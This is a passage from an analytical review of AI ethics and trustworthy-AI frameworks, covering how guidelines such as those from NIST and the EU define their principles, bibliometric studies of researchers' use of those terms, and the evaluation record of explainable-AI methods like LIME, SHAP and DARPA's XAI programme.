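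*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) is the best-known attempt to measure agreement. It coded the principles in 84 documents from governments, companies and other organisations, and found convergence on five: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, but no principle appeared in all 84. The documents also differed considerably on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out.

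Fjeld and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, which grouped the contents of 36 documents into eight themes: privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, human control of technology, professional responsibility, and promotion of human values. The more recent documents tended to cover all eight, which suggests that their authors learned from earlier lists or at least copied them.

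In both studies, the amount of agreement depends on how the researchers grouped terms. Jobin and colleagues counted explainability, interpretability and disclosure as forms of transparency. This is a sensible way to find out whether organisations care about the same general subject, but it can't show that they want the same thing, because a call for public disclosure and a call for interpretable models would both count towards the 73 documents listed under transparency.

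The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, looked more closely at fewer documents. Its *Summary of The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI (International Version)* reports that the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom share the same broad principles but define them differently. For example, all five want a human to be responsible when an AI system causes harm, but none has settled how to decide which human. They disagree about who should receive an explanation and what it should explain. They all value privacy but differ on what counts as private and who has to protect it. Not all of them mention malicious attacks when discussing security.

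CSET's table divides six broad themes into 18 specific principles and marks which countries' guidance contains each one. Only two of the 18, managing security risks and disclosure (listed under transparency), appear in all five countries' guidance. Five appear in just one country's guidance, including data minimisation, which means collecting no more data than a system needs. The five countries are close allies and, apart from Japan, have similar legal traditions, so a wider group of countries would probably agree on less.

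The academic literature shows a similar pattern. Göllner and colleagues compared definitions of responsible, trustworthy, ethical and human-centred AI and found that 24% of the terms were common to all four labels. The shared terms were explainability, safety, fairness, accountability, ethics, security, privacy and transparency, which are roughly what any pillar framework lists. This supports the suspicion that the labels are nearly interchangeable. It doesn't show whether researchers keep to any framework's meanings when they use these words in their own papers.

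### Measures, thresholds and conflicts

To settle how to judge a system, a framework would need a measure for each pillar, a threshold for passing, and a rule for cases where improving one pillar makes another worse. The official lists mostly leave these to the reader. NIST says people should use their judgement to choose the metrics and thresholds.

NIST acknowledges that pillars can conflict. Techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate when data are scarce, which can affect fairness. A more interpretable model may be less accurate, or may reveal more about the people in its data. Organisations can measure these trade-offs, but NIST says that how to resolve them depends on the values at stake in each case, and asks only that organisations make the choice openly and justify it.

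The EU group added a section on trade-offs after commenters asked for guidance. It goes further than NIST by treating some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute and by saying that developers should not go ahead with a system in its current form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. This rules out some systems, but it doesn't help a hospital choose between a slightly more accurate diagnostic model and one that doctors can understand.

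Raza and colleagues try harder to fill these gaps than the official frameworks do. They attach specific tests to their pillars, convert each result to a band from 0 ("unacceptable") to 4 ("excellent"), and report a margin of uncertainty. By default, for most measures where higher is better, a score of 80% or more is excellent, 60% to 80% is good, and so on down in steps of 20 points. This makes results easy to read, but 80% on an easy test and 80% on a very hard one fall into the same band.

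They also set three vetoes. Under one, an agent gets a zero for safety and a warning that it is unsuitable for deployment if at least 20% of its actions are unsafe. Yet 19% would count as "adequate" under their general rule for rates that ought to be low. Any threshold creates a jump, but one this large needs evidence that something important changes at 20%, and the framework has not yet been through the trials that might provide that evidence.

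The pillars are also at different stages of development. For a plain language model, the framework's summary lists only self-consistency as a robustness measure, and Raza and colleagues had not yet implemented it in version 1.0. They also don't settle conflicts between pillars. They report the eight results separately so that a strong score can't hide a weak one, and they set no default weights for combining them. If one system scores 4 for safety and 2 for fairness and another scores 2 and 4, the systems tie under equal weights. Under any other weights, the system that scores higher on the more heavily weighted pillar wins. Raza and colleagues require evaluators to declare and justify the weights before scoring, which at least stops them from choosing weights to suit a result they have already seen.

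### Attempts at a common vocabulary

Göllner and colleagues found that existing definitions of responsible AI were inconsistent and proposed their own, in which responsible AI is human-centred, trustworthy, ethical, explainable, privacy-preserving and secure. They treat fairness and accountability as parts of ethics and replace transparency with explainability. Their definition would make the literature more consistent if others adopted it, but until then it adds another overlapping list. It also rearranges the labels by making trustworthy AI one part of responsible AI, whereas the EU group had made ethical AI one part of trustworthy AI.

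Another approach is to connect the lists without changing them. *An ontological approach to foster the convergence, interoperability and operationalization of frameworks* (Pileggi, 2026) does this with an ontology, a formal description of a subject's concepts and the relations between them that software can search. The ontology contains two frameworks, Australia's eight AI ethics principles and the EU guidelines, and marks some of their concepts as equivalent. For example, it links "fairness" in one to "fairness" in the other, and does the same for "accountability", which is a principle in Australia's framework and a requirement in the EU's. Users can then look up which principles the frameworks share, how each describes a given principle, or what is unique to one of them.

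This could save time for a company that has to deal with several frameworks, but it is less clear that it brings the frameworks closer together. The software can store a link between two definitions of fairness, but a person has to decide whether they match, and CSET's comparison shows that frameworks often define the same term differently. Pileggi acknowledges that partial matches can introduce inaccuracies, and expects each new framework to add less to the ontology as it comes to include more of the concepts they share. Testing that prediction would measure how much the frameworks repeat each other, but two frameworks are too few to test it. Nobody outside the project has validated the ontology so far. Competing ontologies include one based on the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and another based on requirements for trustworthy AI.

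Standard definitions have carried over better from one framework to another. NIST took its definitions of reliability, accuracy, robustness and safety from ISO/IEC TS 5723, and more than three years later Raza and colleagues used the same wording for accuracy and robustness. This is a modest example of frameworks building on a shared base. But the case of adversarial attacks shows that people can share a definition and still disagree about what it covers.

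### The case for a checklist

The frameworks were arguably never meant to be theories, though much of this criticism treats them as failed ones. Smuha explains that the Commission asked for common guidelines because ethical principles for AI were multiplying, in Europe and elsewhere. A company selling across the EU's single market could not tell which set to follow. Agreeing on a single list would help, even if another list would have done just as well. Smuha also calls the guidelines a starting point for debate and a "living document", so gaps in the first version are not necessarily failures.

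A short list of broad words is useful because it reminds an engineer who thinks only about accuracy to ask about privacy, and it gives a buyer and a supplier common headings. It can also win the support of people who would never agree on a detailed standard, as the EU group's negotiations suggest. Leaving out thresholds can also be sensible, because an error rate that is tolerable for film recommendations would be unacceptable for medical diagnosis.

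The defence works best for setting an agenda. It is weaker when organisations need to compare systems or accept one another's assessments, because both sides must then mean the same thing by the same words. CSET warns that differences in definition could substantially affect trade and the ability of countries' systems to work together. The defence also doesn't help researchers judge whether one method is better than another, which requires a shared measure.

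More specific documents could supply some of the missing detail. NIST is developing a version of its framework for critical infrastructure, which will keep the same characteristics and help operators turn them into requirements they can give to developers. A power company and its supplier could then agree on what "resilient" means for a particular system and check whether the system meets that definition.

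## Do researchers use and cite the frameworks?

Researchers often use the same words as the frameworks, but many used them before the frameworks existed. The papers they cite most are about particular methods, attacks and defences, and their specialties don't exactly match the pillars.

Much of the evidence comes from three studies by researchers at CSET, who searched AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for NIST's terms. NIST's framework came after those papers, so the studies can show whether NIST chose words that researchers already used, but not whether the framework influenced them. The EU's 2019 guidelines had less than three years to influence the papers studied.

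### What researchers mean by the words

Probasco and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers of 2021 for each of their 13 terms (650 papers in all) and compared the usage with NIST's definitions. Toney and Probasco then measured how widely each term had spread by counting the research clusters, out of about 166,000, that contained an AI paper using it.

| Term | Clusters containing it | Use in the 50 most cited papers of 2021 |
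|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 15,103 | Over half in NIST's sense; about a third on making something other than AI reliable |
| Safety | 9,120 | About half in NIST's sense; half on using AI to make something else safer |
| Robustness | 8,758 | Mostly in NIST's sense, often in comparison with another method |
| Bias | 7,334 | Nearly two-thirds technical; the rest on racial or gender bias |
| Security | 6,882 | Roughly half on using AI for security; eight papers mention it in passing |
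| Interpretability | 4,070 | Mostly on explaining the outputs of deep learning |
| Trust | 3,823 | 40 of 50 also use another of the terms |
| Privacy | 2,620 | Nearly all in NIST's sense, and mostly on federated learning |
| Transparency | 1,867 | Largely in NIST's sense; over two-thirds also use another term |
| Explainability | 1,802 | Mostly within explainable AI |
| Resilience | 1,188 | Two-thirds in NIST's sense; about a third on other systems |
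| Fairness | 958 | Mostly in NIST's sense |
| Accountability | 608 | In NIST's sense, but mostly discussing the concept |

NIST is concerned with whether an AI system is itself reliable, safe and secure, but many researchers want to use AI to make something else reliable or secure, such as a tunnel-boring machine or a computer network. Roughly half of the 50 "security" papers were of this kind. Another eight used the word only in passing, including one that mentioned food security to explain why a crop-monitoring algorithm would be useful. At most about a third were about the security of AI.

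Even when a paper uses a term as a framework defines it, the term can convey little. Many of the papers that used "reliable" in NIST's sense were claiming that their own method gave reliable results, which almost any author might say. "Robustness" was more informative because authors often claimed that one method was more robust than another, which other researchers can check.

Probasco and colleagues give two different results for "bias". Their executive summary describes researchers as evenly split between the technical sense and unfair discrimination, as does a one-page version. In the body of the report, nearly two-thirds of the 50 abstracts use the technical sense and about a third deal with discrimination. The figures in the body are more reliable because they come from the description of the actual reading, and Probasco and colleagues kept the higher figure for the technical sense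 when they published the work again in 2024. All these proportions are rough, because highly cited papers may not be typical.

### Policy documents and research papers

*Trust Issues* (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco 2024) compares the same research papers with ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six terms appeared consistently in the policy documents: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Four of these (accountability, explainability, fairness and transparency) were among the five rarest terms in the research papers. In 2021, 14,812 AI papers used "reliability" or "reliable" in the title or abstract, while 276 used "accountability" or "accountable".

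Part of this gap arises because "reliable" is an everyday word. Even if a third of the 14,812 papers were about the reliability of other things, as in the sample of 50, about 9,900 would remain, still 36 times the figure for accountability.

Most of the 50 accountability papers discussed what accountability is or why it matters, whereas papers on the other terms usually proposed or tested a method. Making somebody answer for an AI system's mistakes depends largely on laws and organisations, so AI researchers may have less to contribute. Toney-Wails and colleagues think governments and researchers could overcome their differences over definitions, but see a more noticeable gap in what the two groups emphasise. Their paper reuses the earlier sample, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier findings.

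Frameworks present their pillars as a set, but researchers seldom mention them together. Probasco and colleagues found that 88% of the papers used only one of the 13 terms. The most common pair, reliability and robustness, appeared in 4,500 papers, or 1.4% of the total. The most common trio, reliability, safety and security, appeared in 286, or less than 0.1%. A paper can contribute to one pillar without naming the others, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But frameworks, unlike separate specialties, could prompt work on how the pillars affect one another, such as whether protecting privacy makes a model less fair. Titles and abstracts show little sign of such work.

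Conference organisers did more to bring the terms together. Probasco and colleagues checked the calls for papers of 11 leading AI conferences. In 2019 none mentioned fairness, accountability or transparency. By 2023 six mentioned fairness, six accountability and five transparency. AAAI, a large conference, requires authors to choose keywords from an official list, which included two of NIST's terms in 2019 and ten in 2021. In 2023 ICML, a machine learning conference, had a category called "Trustworthy Machine Learning", which covered accountability, causality, fairness, privacy and robustness.

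Probasco and colleagues regard the groupings in these calls as reflecting NIST's concerns, but they are at least as likely to come from the name of the FAT/ML workshop. Four of the 2023 calls listed fairness, accountability and transparency together, as the workshop's name had since 2014. NIST pairs accountability with transparency and lists fairness separately.

### Specialties and pillars

Toney and Probasco's clusters better reflect how researchers organise their work, because they are based on citations rather than words. The share of papers using at least one term ranged from 25% in a cluster on detecting fake irises to 52% in one on explainable machine learning. Toney and Probasco then read the titles of the core papers in all 18 clusters and judged them relevant to trustworthy AI.

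The number of clusters depends heavily on the 25% cut-off, which the researchers based on earlier CSET work on locating AI research. A cut-off of 31% would have removed eight of the 18, including those on algorithmic fairness and differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits what published results can reveal about any one person. Both subjects are central to trustworthy AI, so the share of papers using NIST's words is a poor measure of relevance.

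Few of the clusters correspond to a whole pillar. Six deal with adversarial attacks, including three about fooling face or iris recognition. Privacy work is spread across clusters on federated learning, differential privacy, images and speech. One cluster covers algorithmic fairness, and another covers gender bias in word embeddings, which are numerical representations of words. Neither accountability nor transparency is the leading term in any cluster.

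This arrangement makes sense for cumulative research because people who work on differential privacy can use each other's proofs and code. Someone who blurs faces in photographs may have nothing to exchange with someone who studies medical records, even if both call their topic "privacy".

Some specialties did adopt more of the vocabulary. Three clusters grew rapidly from around 2017, and the share of their papers that used at least one of the terms also rose: from 25% to 57% for adversarial attacks, from 24% to 45% for federated learning, and from 42% to 63% for explainable machine learning. The growth began before the EU published its guidelines, so the guidelines can't have started it. They may have encouraged it later, or researchers and governments may have been responding to the same public worries.

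### The most cited papers

Toney and Probasco also listed the ten papers that the 18 clusters cite most.

| Paper | Subject | References from the 18 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| "Why Should I Trust You?" | Explanation (LIME) | 4,364 |
| Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks | Adversarial attacks | 4,139 |
| Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks | Adversarial attacks | 3,674 |
| Grad-CAM | Explanation | 3,070 |
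| Federated Machine Learning | Federated learning | 2,852 |
| Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data | Federated learning | 2,797 |
| A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions | Explanation (SHAP) | 2,761 |
| DeepFool | Adversarial attacks | 2,739 |
| Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks | Adversarial attacks | 2,669 |
| Adversarial Examples in the Physical World | Adversarial attacks | 2,288 |

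None of the ten is a pillar framework. Most offer something that other researchers can run, attack or try to beat. LIME, for example, explains a prediction by making small changes to the input and fitting a simple model to the results. Later researchers can run LIME and their own method on the same model and compare the explanations, even if LIME's are poor. A list of desirable properties gives researchers less to work with.

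The five papers on adversarial attacks are all in one cluster, but the NIST terms in their titles and abstracts, which include "robustness", "reliable", "security" and "interpretable", come from three pillars. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, which helped to start research on adversarial attacks against deep learning, contains only "interpretable", so a keyword count would put it under interpretability. NIST and other frameworks disagree about where adversarial attacks belong, but researchers still recognised a common problem and cited one another's work on it.

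The list favours older papers and larger clusters. Nine of the ten had appeared by 2017, while Barredo Arrieta and colleagues first posted their survey, with its three pillars of responsible AI, in October 2019. Liu and colleagues' framework and NIST's both came out after the period the data cover. No fairness paper made the top ten either, although fairness has its own cluster, so a work's absence from the list doesn't mean that researchers ignored it.

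The totals also don't show whether papers influenced people outside their own specialty. Almost all of the 4,364 references to LIME could have come from other work on explanation. Toney and Probasco address this with a chart that links two clusters when one cites the other more than four times in a year. They suggest that the dense links may come from the shared theme of trustworthy AI. But most of these clusters study deep neural networks and would probably cite some of the same work anyway. Five citations a year is also a low threshold for the larger clusters.

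### Research on trustworthiness itself

The frameworks might matter more to people who study trustworthiness directly. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers published from 2018 onwards at FAccT and at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. They found 241 that used the word "trustworthiness" outside the reference list, and 43 that met their criteria for engaging with it.

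Some of the other 198 papers took trustworthiness seriously. The reviewers excluded six extended abstracts, along with surveys and papers that discussed trustworthiness without a way to measure it or put it into practice. A careful philosophical paper on what makes a system worthy of trust could fail these criteria.

Nine of the 43 papers rely on an established definition or model. Eight of those use models of trust from research on organisations and automation, including one in which trust depends on the other person's ability, benevolence and integrity. The reviewers list only one paper under the NIST and ISO definitions, *Trust Issues*, which is about the frameworks' vocabulary.

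Mehrotra and colleagues also matched the 43 papers to the characteristics in ISO's vocabulary. Transparency appeared in 21 papers, accountability and explainability in 12 each, and reliability and safety in only three each. In AI research as a whole, reliability is the most common of these terms and accountability the least common. The priorities at FAccT and AIES are therefore closer to those of the policy documents than the priorities of AI research as a whole are. This similarity doesn't show that researchers took their priorities from the frameworks, since Mehrotra and colleagues did the matching themselves and FAccT has had fairness, accountability and transparency in its name from the start.

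Frameworks may influence why people do this research more than how they do it. About half of the 43 papers gave regulations, guidelines or ethical considerations as a motive, but that category is too broad to isolate the effect of any framework. The methods vary widely, from questionnaires and interviews to measures of a model's accuracy. In 34 of the papers, the researchers did not explicitly verify or validate their approach, and five of the other nine did so with surveys. Later researchers would find it hard to improve on these results without first settling what the earlier ones had measured.

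Other researchers have studied whether people do trust AI, rather than whether they should. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,156 such studies from 2000 to 2023 and the 36,306 works they cite. The subject has grown quickly. A Google Scholar search for "trust in AI" gave 157 results for the years up to 2017 and 7,310 for 2021 to 2023. But Benk and colleagues describe the research as fragmented and still mostly exploratory. They think researchers have moved on to new applications so fast that few have explored the concept of trust in depth. Their data, which run two years past CSET's, give no reason to think the field became more unified as it grew.

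The term "responsible AI" has had a similar history. Zhang and colleagues traced the topics of their 17,799 articles back to five starting points in 2015: artificial intelligence, computer security, internet privacy, encryption and computer networks. All five were established subjects with their own problems. The search terms made some of these starting points likely, because they included "privacy" and "security". The printed search also misspells the stem of "transparency" as "transparan", which would have missed relevant papers if the researchers ran it that way.

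Zhang and colleagues mapped which terms occur together in the 380 articles that use the term "responsible AI". They describe the map as scattered, without clear boundaries or communities, but later call it a cohesive synthesis. They suggest that such disorder is natural when a new field emerges. The number of these articles began to rise sharply only in 2021, and the data end in 2023, so it may have been too early to tell whether the field was incoherent or just new.

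According to *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which draws on a discussion among institute leaders at George Washington University, there is still no widespread agreement on what "trustworthy AI" means, because people bring different worldviews to the term. The paper calls trust a "boundary object", a sociological term for something that different groups can use in their own ways while working together. If that is right, researchers from several disciplines could organise a project around a framework without agreeing on its terms, but they would have trouble comparing their results.

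### What a citation count can show

At least one paper containing a pillar framework is very widely cited. The survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues has 9,856 citations in the Scopus database. This figure is not comparable with LIME's total in the table above, because Scopus counts citations from many fields, while Toney and Probasco counted only references from their 18 clusters.

The total may also exaggerate interest in the pillars. Most of the survey is about explainable AI, and it covers fairness and accountability as part of a broader discussion of responsible AI. Researchers might cite it for its definition of explainability, for its classification of methods, or in an opening paragraph to show that the subject is important. Only reading the citing sentences would show which of these is most common. Silva's newer figures, which run to 2025, don't settle this either, because they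 show how many papers deal with safety or ethics but not which works those papers cite or why.

The indirect evidence suggests that researchers mostly cite frameworks as background. Göllner and colleagues found that very few papers set out what responsible AI consists of, and authors who don't do this are unlikely to be using any list of pillars in detail. There are exceptions, such as Raza and colleagues' reuse of the ISO definitions.

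## Did explainable AI build on its own results?

Many explanation methods build on earlier ones, but researchers have seldom shown that the newer methods explain a model any better. They test explanations in different ways, and most papers don't test them with people. The clearest progress has come where researchers agreed on exactly what an explanation should achieve.

### How LIME and SHAP explain a prediction

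Much of this research starts from LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), which are also among the most cited works in papers on trustworthy AI. Both are feature attribution methods, which score how much each feature of an input, such as a symptom in a patient's record, contributed to the model's output.

LIME fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, and the weights are the explanation. It fits this model to the original model's outputs for many altered copies of the input, such as a record with some symptoms deleted, and counts the copies closest to the input most heavily. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, quote an example from LIME's inventors in which a model diagnoses flu. The explanation shows that sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it, so a doctor can judge whether the model's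 reasons make sense.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. It adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the prediction, and averages the changes over every possible order. Suppose a model puts the chance of flu at 10% given no information about the patient, 40% given only the sneezing, 30% given only the headache, and 80% given both. Sneezing adds 30 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its score is 40. Headache adds 20 or 40, so its score is 30. The two scores add up to 70 points, the full rise from 10% to 80%.

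With n features, the score of feature i is the sum, over every set S of the other features, of

|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of features in S and v(S) is the model's expected output when it knows only those features. Twenty features form more than a million sets, so in practice SHAP usually estimates the scores.

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee built SHAP directly on LIME and tried to improve on it. They showed that LIME and several other methods all explain a prediction with the same kind of sum, and they used the Shapley value to choose the weights.

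Both methods still leave important choices to the user. LIME's user has to decide how close a copy must be to the original to count heavily. Suppose a model's loan score rises with income up to $50,000 and then stays flat. For an applicant who earns $60,000, a narrow neighbourhood gives income no weight, while a wide one gives it a positive weight. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, object that LIME's definition doesn't specify what this setting is supposed to control. SHAP's user has to decide which values replace a feature when it is treated as unknown. They can come from randomly chosen patients or from patients who resemble this one, and the two choices can produce different scores.

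### What DARPA's programme produced

DARPA's explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, was a good opportunity to compare methods because one funder was paying 11 teams to develop them. DARPA's progress report of November 2017 set out a two-phase plan. The teams would first demonstrate their systems on problems they had proposed themselves. In the second phase, called "Comparative Evaluations", they would refine the systems on common problems in two areas: helping an analyst search images and video, and helping an operator direct autonomous vehicles.

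By 2019, the plan had changed. Gunning and Aha describe the second phase as a series of evaluations on problems that the developers and the programme's evaluator, the Naval Research Laboratory, would choose. In *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program: A Retrospective* (*Applied AI Letters*, 2021), Gunning, Vorm and colleagues explain that the programme dropped the common problems to explore a wider range.

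The choice made sense for an agency that wanted to offer future developers a portfolio of techniques. The teams were working on projects as different as the strategy game StarCraft II, driving simulators and cooking videos, so any single test would have suited some of their methods better than others. But the choice also meant that nobody could rank the methods. Under the evaluation framework, each team was asked to compare people who used its system with explanations, with partial explanations and without any, and to include a good system that offered none. These comparisons could show only whether a team's own explanations helped.

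The programme produced an unusual amount of evidence from people. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 DARPA presentation, Turek counts 12,700 participants. About 10,800 worked through a study by themselves, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and a researcher guided the other 1,900. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help, and were more useful when the AI was wrong. Explanations that took too much effort to understand could hinder people.

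The finding about preferences is the least informative of these. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used a chess-teaching assistant to show that most explanations, correct or not, make users more satisfied. The findings about difficulty and error are more useful because later researchers can use them to predict when explanations will bring a benefit.

Some individual results were also easy to build on. A technique called Guided Zoom checks whether an image classifier relies on the right parts of a picture. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on bird photographs, and by 1.4 points each on dogs and aircraft. Other researchers could try to beat those figures, although they measure classification accuracy rather than how well people understand the classifier. In another study, radiologists saw examples chosen to explain an AI system's diagnoses of collapsed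 lungs. They could then predict the system's answer better than they could predict the condition itself. They had learned how the system behaved, which is different from learning to make better diagnoses.

The team that worked on StarCraft II reported its lessons in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021). Players could choose when to let an AI helper act for them, so they had a good reason to learn its strengths and weaknesses. The researchers first had to correct some "impressively wrong" beliefs about the helper, and they found that players with more accurate beliefs worked better with it.

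The programme's shared toolkit, XAITK, has outlasted the programme. It combines a searchable collection of the teams' separate contributions with a more integrated software framework. The software company Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million contract to continue work on XAITK and another toolkit for the US Department of Defense. Shared code makes methods easier to reuse, but developers still have to work out which one to choose.

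### What the audits counted

Several research teams have since checked how many explanation papers test their methods on people. The largest audit is by Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They collected 18,254 papers from the Scopus database and read the 253 whose titles or abstracts mentioned human testing. They found that 128 had tested an explanation method on people, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

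Moshkovitz and colleagues looked at 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences, mostly from 2023 and 2024. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do. The main contribution was a new method in 77% of the papers, while only 11% formally defined explainability or interpretability. User studies appeared in 11%, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness, which is whether an explanation matches what the model does.

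Suh and colleagues also summarise earlier audits, including those by Miller and colleagues (2017) and Nauta and colleagues (2023). *SoK* (2022) covers explainable machine learning for computer security.

| Audit | Papers covered | Tests on people |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 23 from a 2017 workshop | None |
| *SoK* | Research on computer security | 14%, with a median of 8 participants |
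| Nauta and colleagues | 300 from leading AI conferences | About 1 in 5 |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from Scopus | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from machine learning conferences | 11% |

The figures of 0.7% and 11% need not conflict, because they measure different things. Suh and colleagues read only papers whose title or abstract had a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "feedback". Their search terms do not include "study", so an abstract that said "we ran a user study with 40 participants" would not have qualified unless it also contained one of the other phrases. Neither would a paper that described its experiment only in the main text. The count of 128 papers is therefore a minimum. Suh and colleagues allow for such errors and point out that even a tenfold increase would bring the rate only to 7%.

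The two teams also divided by different totals. The Scopus search covers any paper that mentions explainable AI in its title or abstract. That would include a paper that uses SHAP to find what predicts crop yields and never claims to help a user. Moshkovitz and colleagues kept only papers that were mainly about explaining models. Gemini worked from the papers rather than from a list of phrases.

Their 11% is uncertain. They checked Gemini's answers by hand for 25 random pairs of papers and questions, about one for each of the 20 questions, and agreed with 22 of them. If Gemini wrongly credited 5% of the papers without user studies and missed none of the real ones, the true figure would be about 6%. Still, every audit in the table found that a large majority of papers had no test on people.

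A claim that an explanation helps people needs to be tested on people, but 109 of the 237 relevant papers that Suh and colleagues read had not tested their methods on anyone. Not every explainable AI paper needs a human test. For example, an engineer could plant a known fault in a model and check whether an explanation method finds it. The shortage of human tests may not be specific to explainable AI. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans*, researchers in medicine and in privacy and security told Suh's team that their fields had the same problem.

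The human tests that do exist vary in quality. Of the 128 papers, 13 didn't report how many people took part. Some tested only whether participants found an explanation explainable, or compared it with one that was obviously worse because of grammatical errors or faulty logic. Beating such a baseline is little evidence that a method improves on LIME.

The results of different user studies are also hard to combine. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) reviewed 73 studies that compared at least two conditions, such as an explanation and no explanation. Only 19 used an evaluation framework, such as a standard questionnaire, that another study in the sample also used. Even then, researchers applied the same framework in different ways. Kim and colleagues identified 30 measured qualities, many of which overlapped.

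The review leaves out explanations of images, where practices may differ, and its 19 studies exclude any that used an established questionnaire no other study in the sample had chosen. But *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) also found no unified set of evaluation methods, which it attributes to the field's youth. That explanation is weaker than it seems, because researchers could have started from the framework in DARPA's 2017 report, which covered satisfaction, understanding, performance and trust.

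### Why shared tests are difficult

In most benchmarks, the right answer is known in advance, such as whether a picture shows a cat. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) argues that explanation research usually has no such answer, so researchers invent a standard that suits their own method and use it to judge other methods, even those with a different purpose. The paper compares such benchmarks to advertising space.

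Tests of faithfulness illustrate the difficulty. Researchers can scramble the model's internal settings and check that the explanation changes too. They can also delete the features that the explanation ranks highest and measure how much the prediction changes, or delete those features, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy it has lost. Each test is reasonable, but Moshkovitz and colleagues note that a method can pass one and fail another, which leaves researchers disagreeing about whether the method is faithful.

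OpenXAI, a benchmark from 2022, and Quantus, a software library released at about the same time, were attempts to standardize how explanation methods are evaluated. OpenXAI combines datasets, trained models, metrics and public leaderboards, while Quantus collects many existing metrics in one package. Both make it easier to run the same tests on different methods. Neither establishes which test matters for a particular purpose, so a researcher can still choose the metric on which a new method looks best.

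Researchers can also create artificial data in which they decide which features matter. Haufe and colleagues use such data to show a weakness in LIME, SHAP and many other methods. In one example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Suppose healthy younger people have a reading of 120, healthy older people have a reading of 140, and the disease adds 20. A reading of 140 then means that a younger person is ill and an older person is well. The model has to use age as well as blood pressure to predict the disease, so LIME and SHAP give age a score, even though the disease is equally common at every age. A doctor who sees that score might conclude that age affects the risk.

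Whether this is an error depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to know what the model computes should learn that it uses age, but an explanation that highlights age could mislead a scientist looking for causes of the disease. Haufe and colleagues argue that most intended uses of these methods are like the scientist's, and that users commonly misread the scores. Their test gives a definite answer only because they first defined what "important" should mean, so other researchers could reject that definition and keep using LIME.

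These shared tests have not become standard. Haufe and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that tests on artificial data with known answers were still not part of the usual toolkit. In software engineering, *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for Machine/Deep Learning-based Software Engineering Research* (2024) found that only 36 studies, or about a third, used an existing benchmark, while 28.7% created their own. Neither source counts the users of OpenXAI or Quantus. But if either tool had become the standard benchmark for explanations, as MNIST was for handwritten digits, Moshkovitz and colleagues would probably not have found evaluation so fragmented four years later.

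Counterfactual explanations have a better record. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that would change the model's decision, such as "you would have got the loan with $5,000 more income". Researchers can check this by making the change and running the model again. Because the goal was precise, they could also see a fault in it, which was that the smallest change might be to the applicant's age or race. In 2019, Ustun and colleagues restricted the changes to those a person could make, and in 2020 a method called DiCE provided several different changes to choose from. Both kept the original problem and improved the solution. However, the explanations still describe only the model. As Haufe and colleagues warn, a change that turns a rejection into an approval won't necessarily make the applicant more likely to repay.

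### Was mechanistic interpretability a rebranding?

Many researchers now study what happens inside neural networks under the name "mechanistic interpretability". *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an attempt to identify how a model's components, such as neurons and layers, work together to carry out algorithms. LIME, by contrast, uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

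Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) show in *Mechanistic?* that researchers use the word "mechanistic" in four ways. The narrowest requires a claim about cause and effect inside the model, and a broader one covers any study of a model's internals. The other two are cultural, referring either to a particular community of researchers or to interpretability research as a whole. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion to a divide between researchers who had long worked on interpreting language models and a newer community that developed in parallel. Some of the older group then adopted the newer group's name.

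In the broader technical sense, the research is older than its popularity suggests. DARPA's 2017 report includes Network Dissection, a technique from MIT that labels individual units in an image network with the concepts they respond to. The report also shows an "audit trail", which traces the most strongly activated path through the network to an output. One of DARPA's teams wanted to turn such labels into sentences explaining, for example, that an image was classified as a bicycle because the network detected two wheels and handlebars. Olah and colleagues later made similar ideas central to mechanistic interpretability in *Zoom In* (2020), which looks for meaningful features in a network and the "circuits" that connect them. The similarity shows that the basic aim was not new, though it doesn't prove that anybody rediscovered the earlier work.

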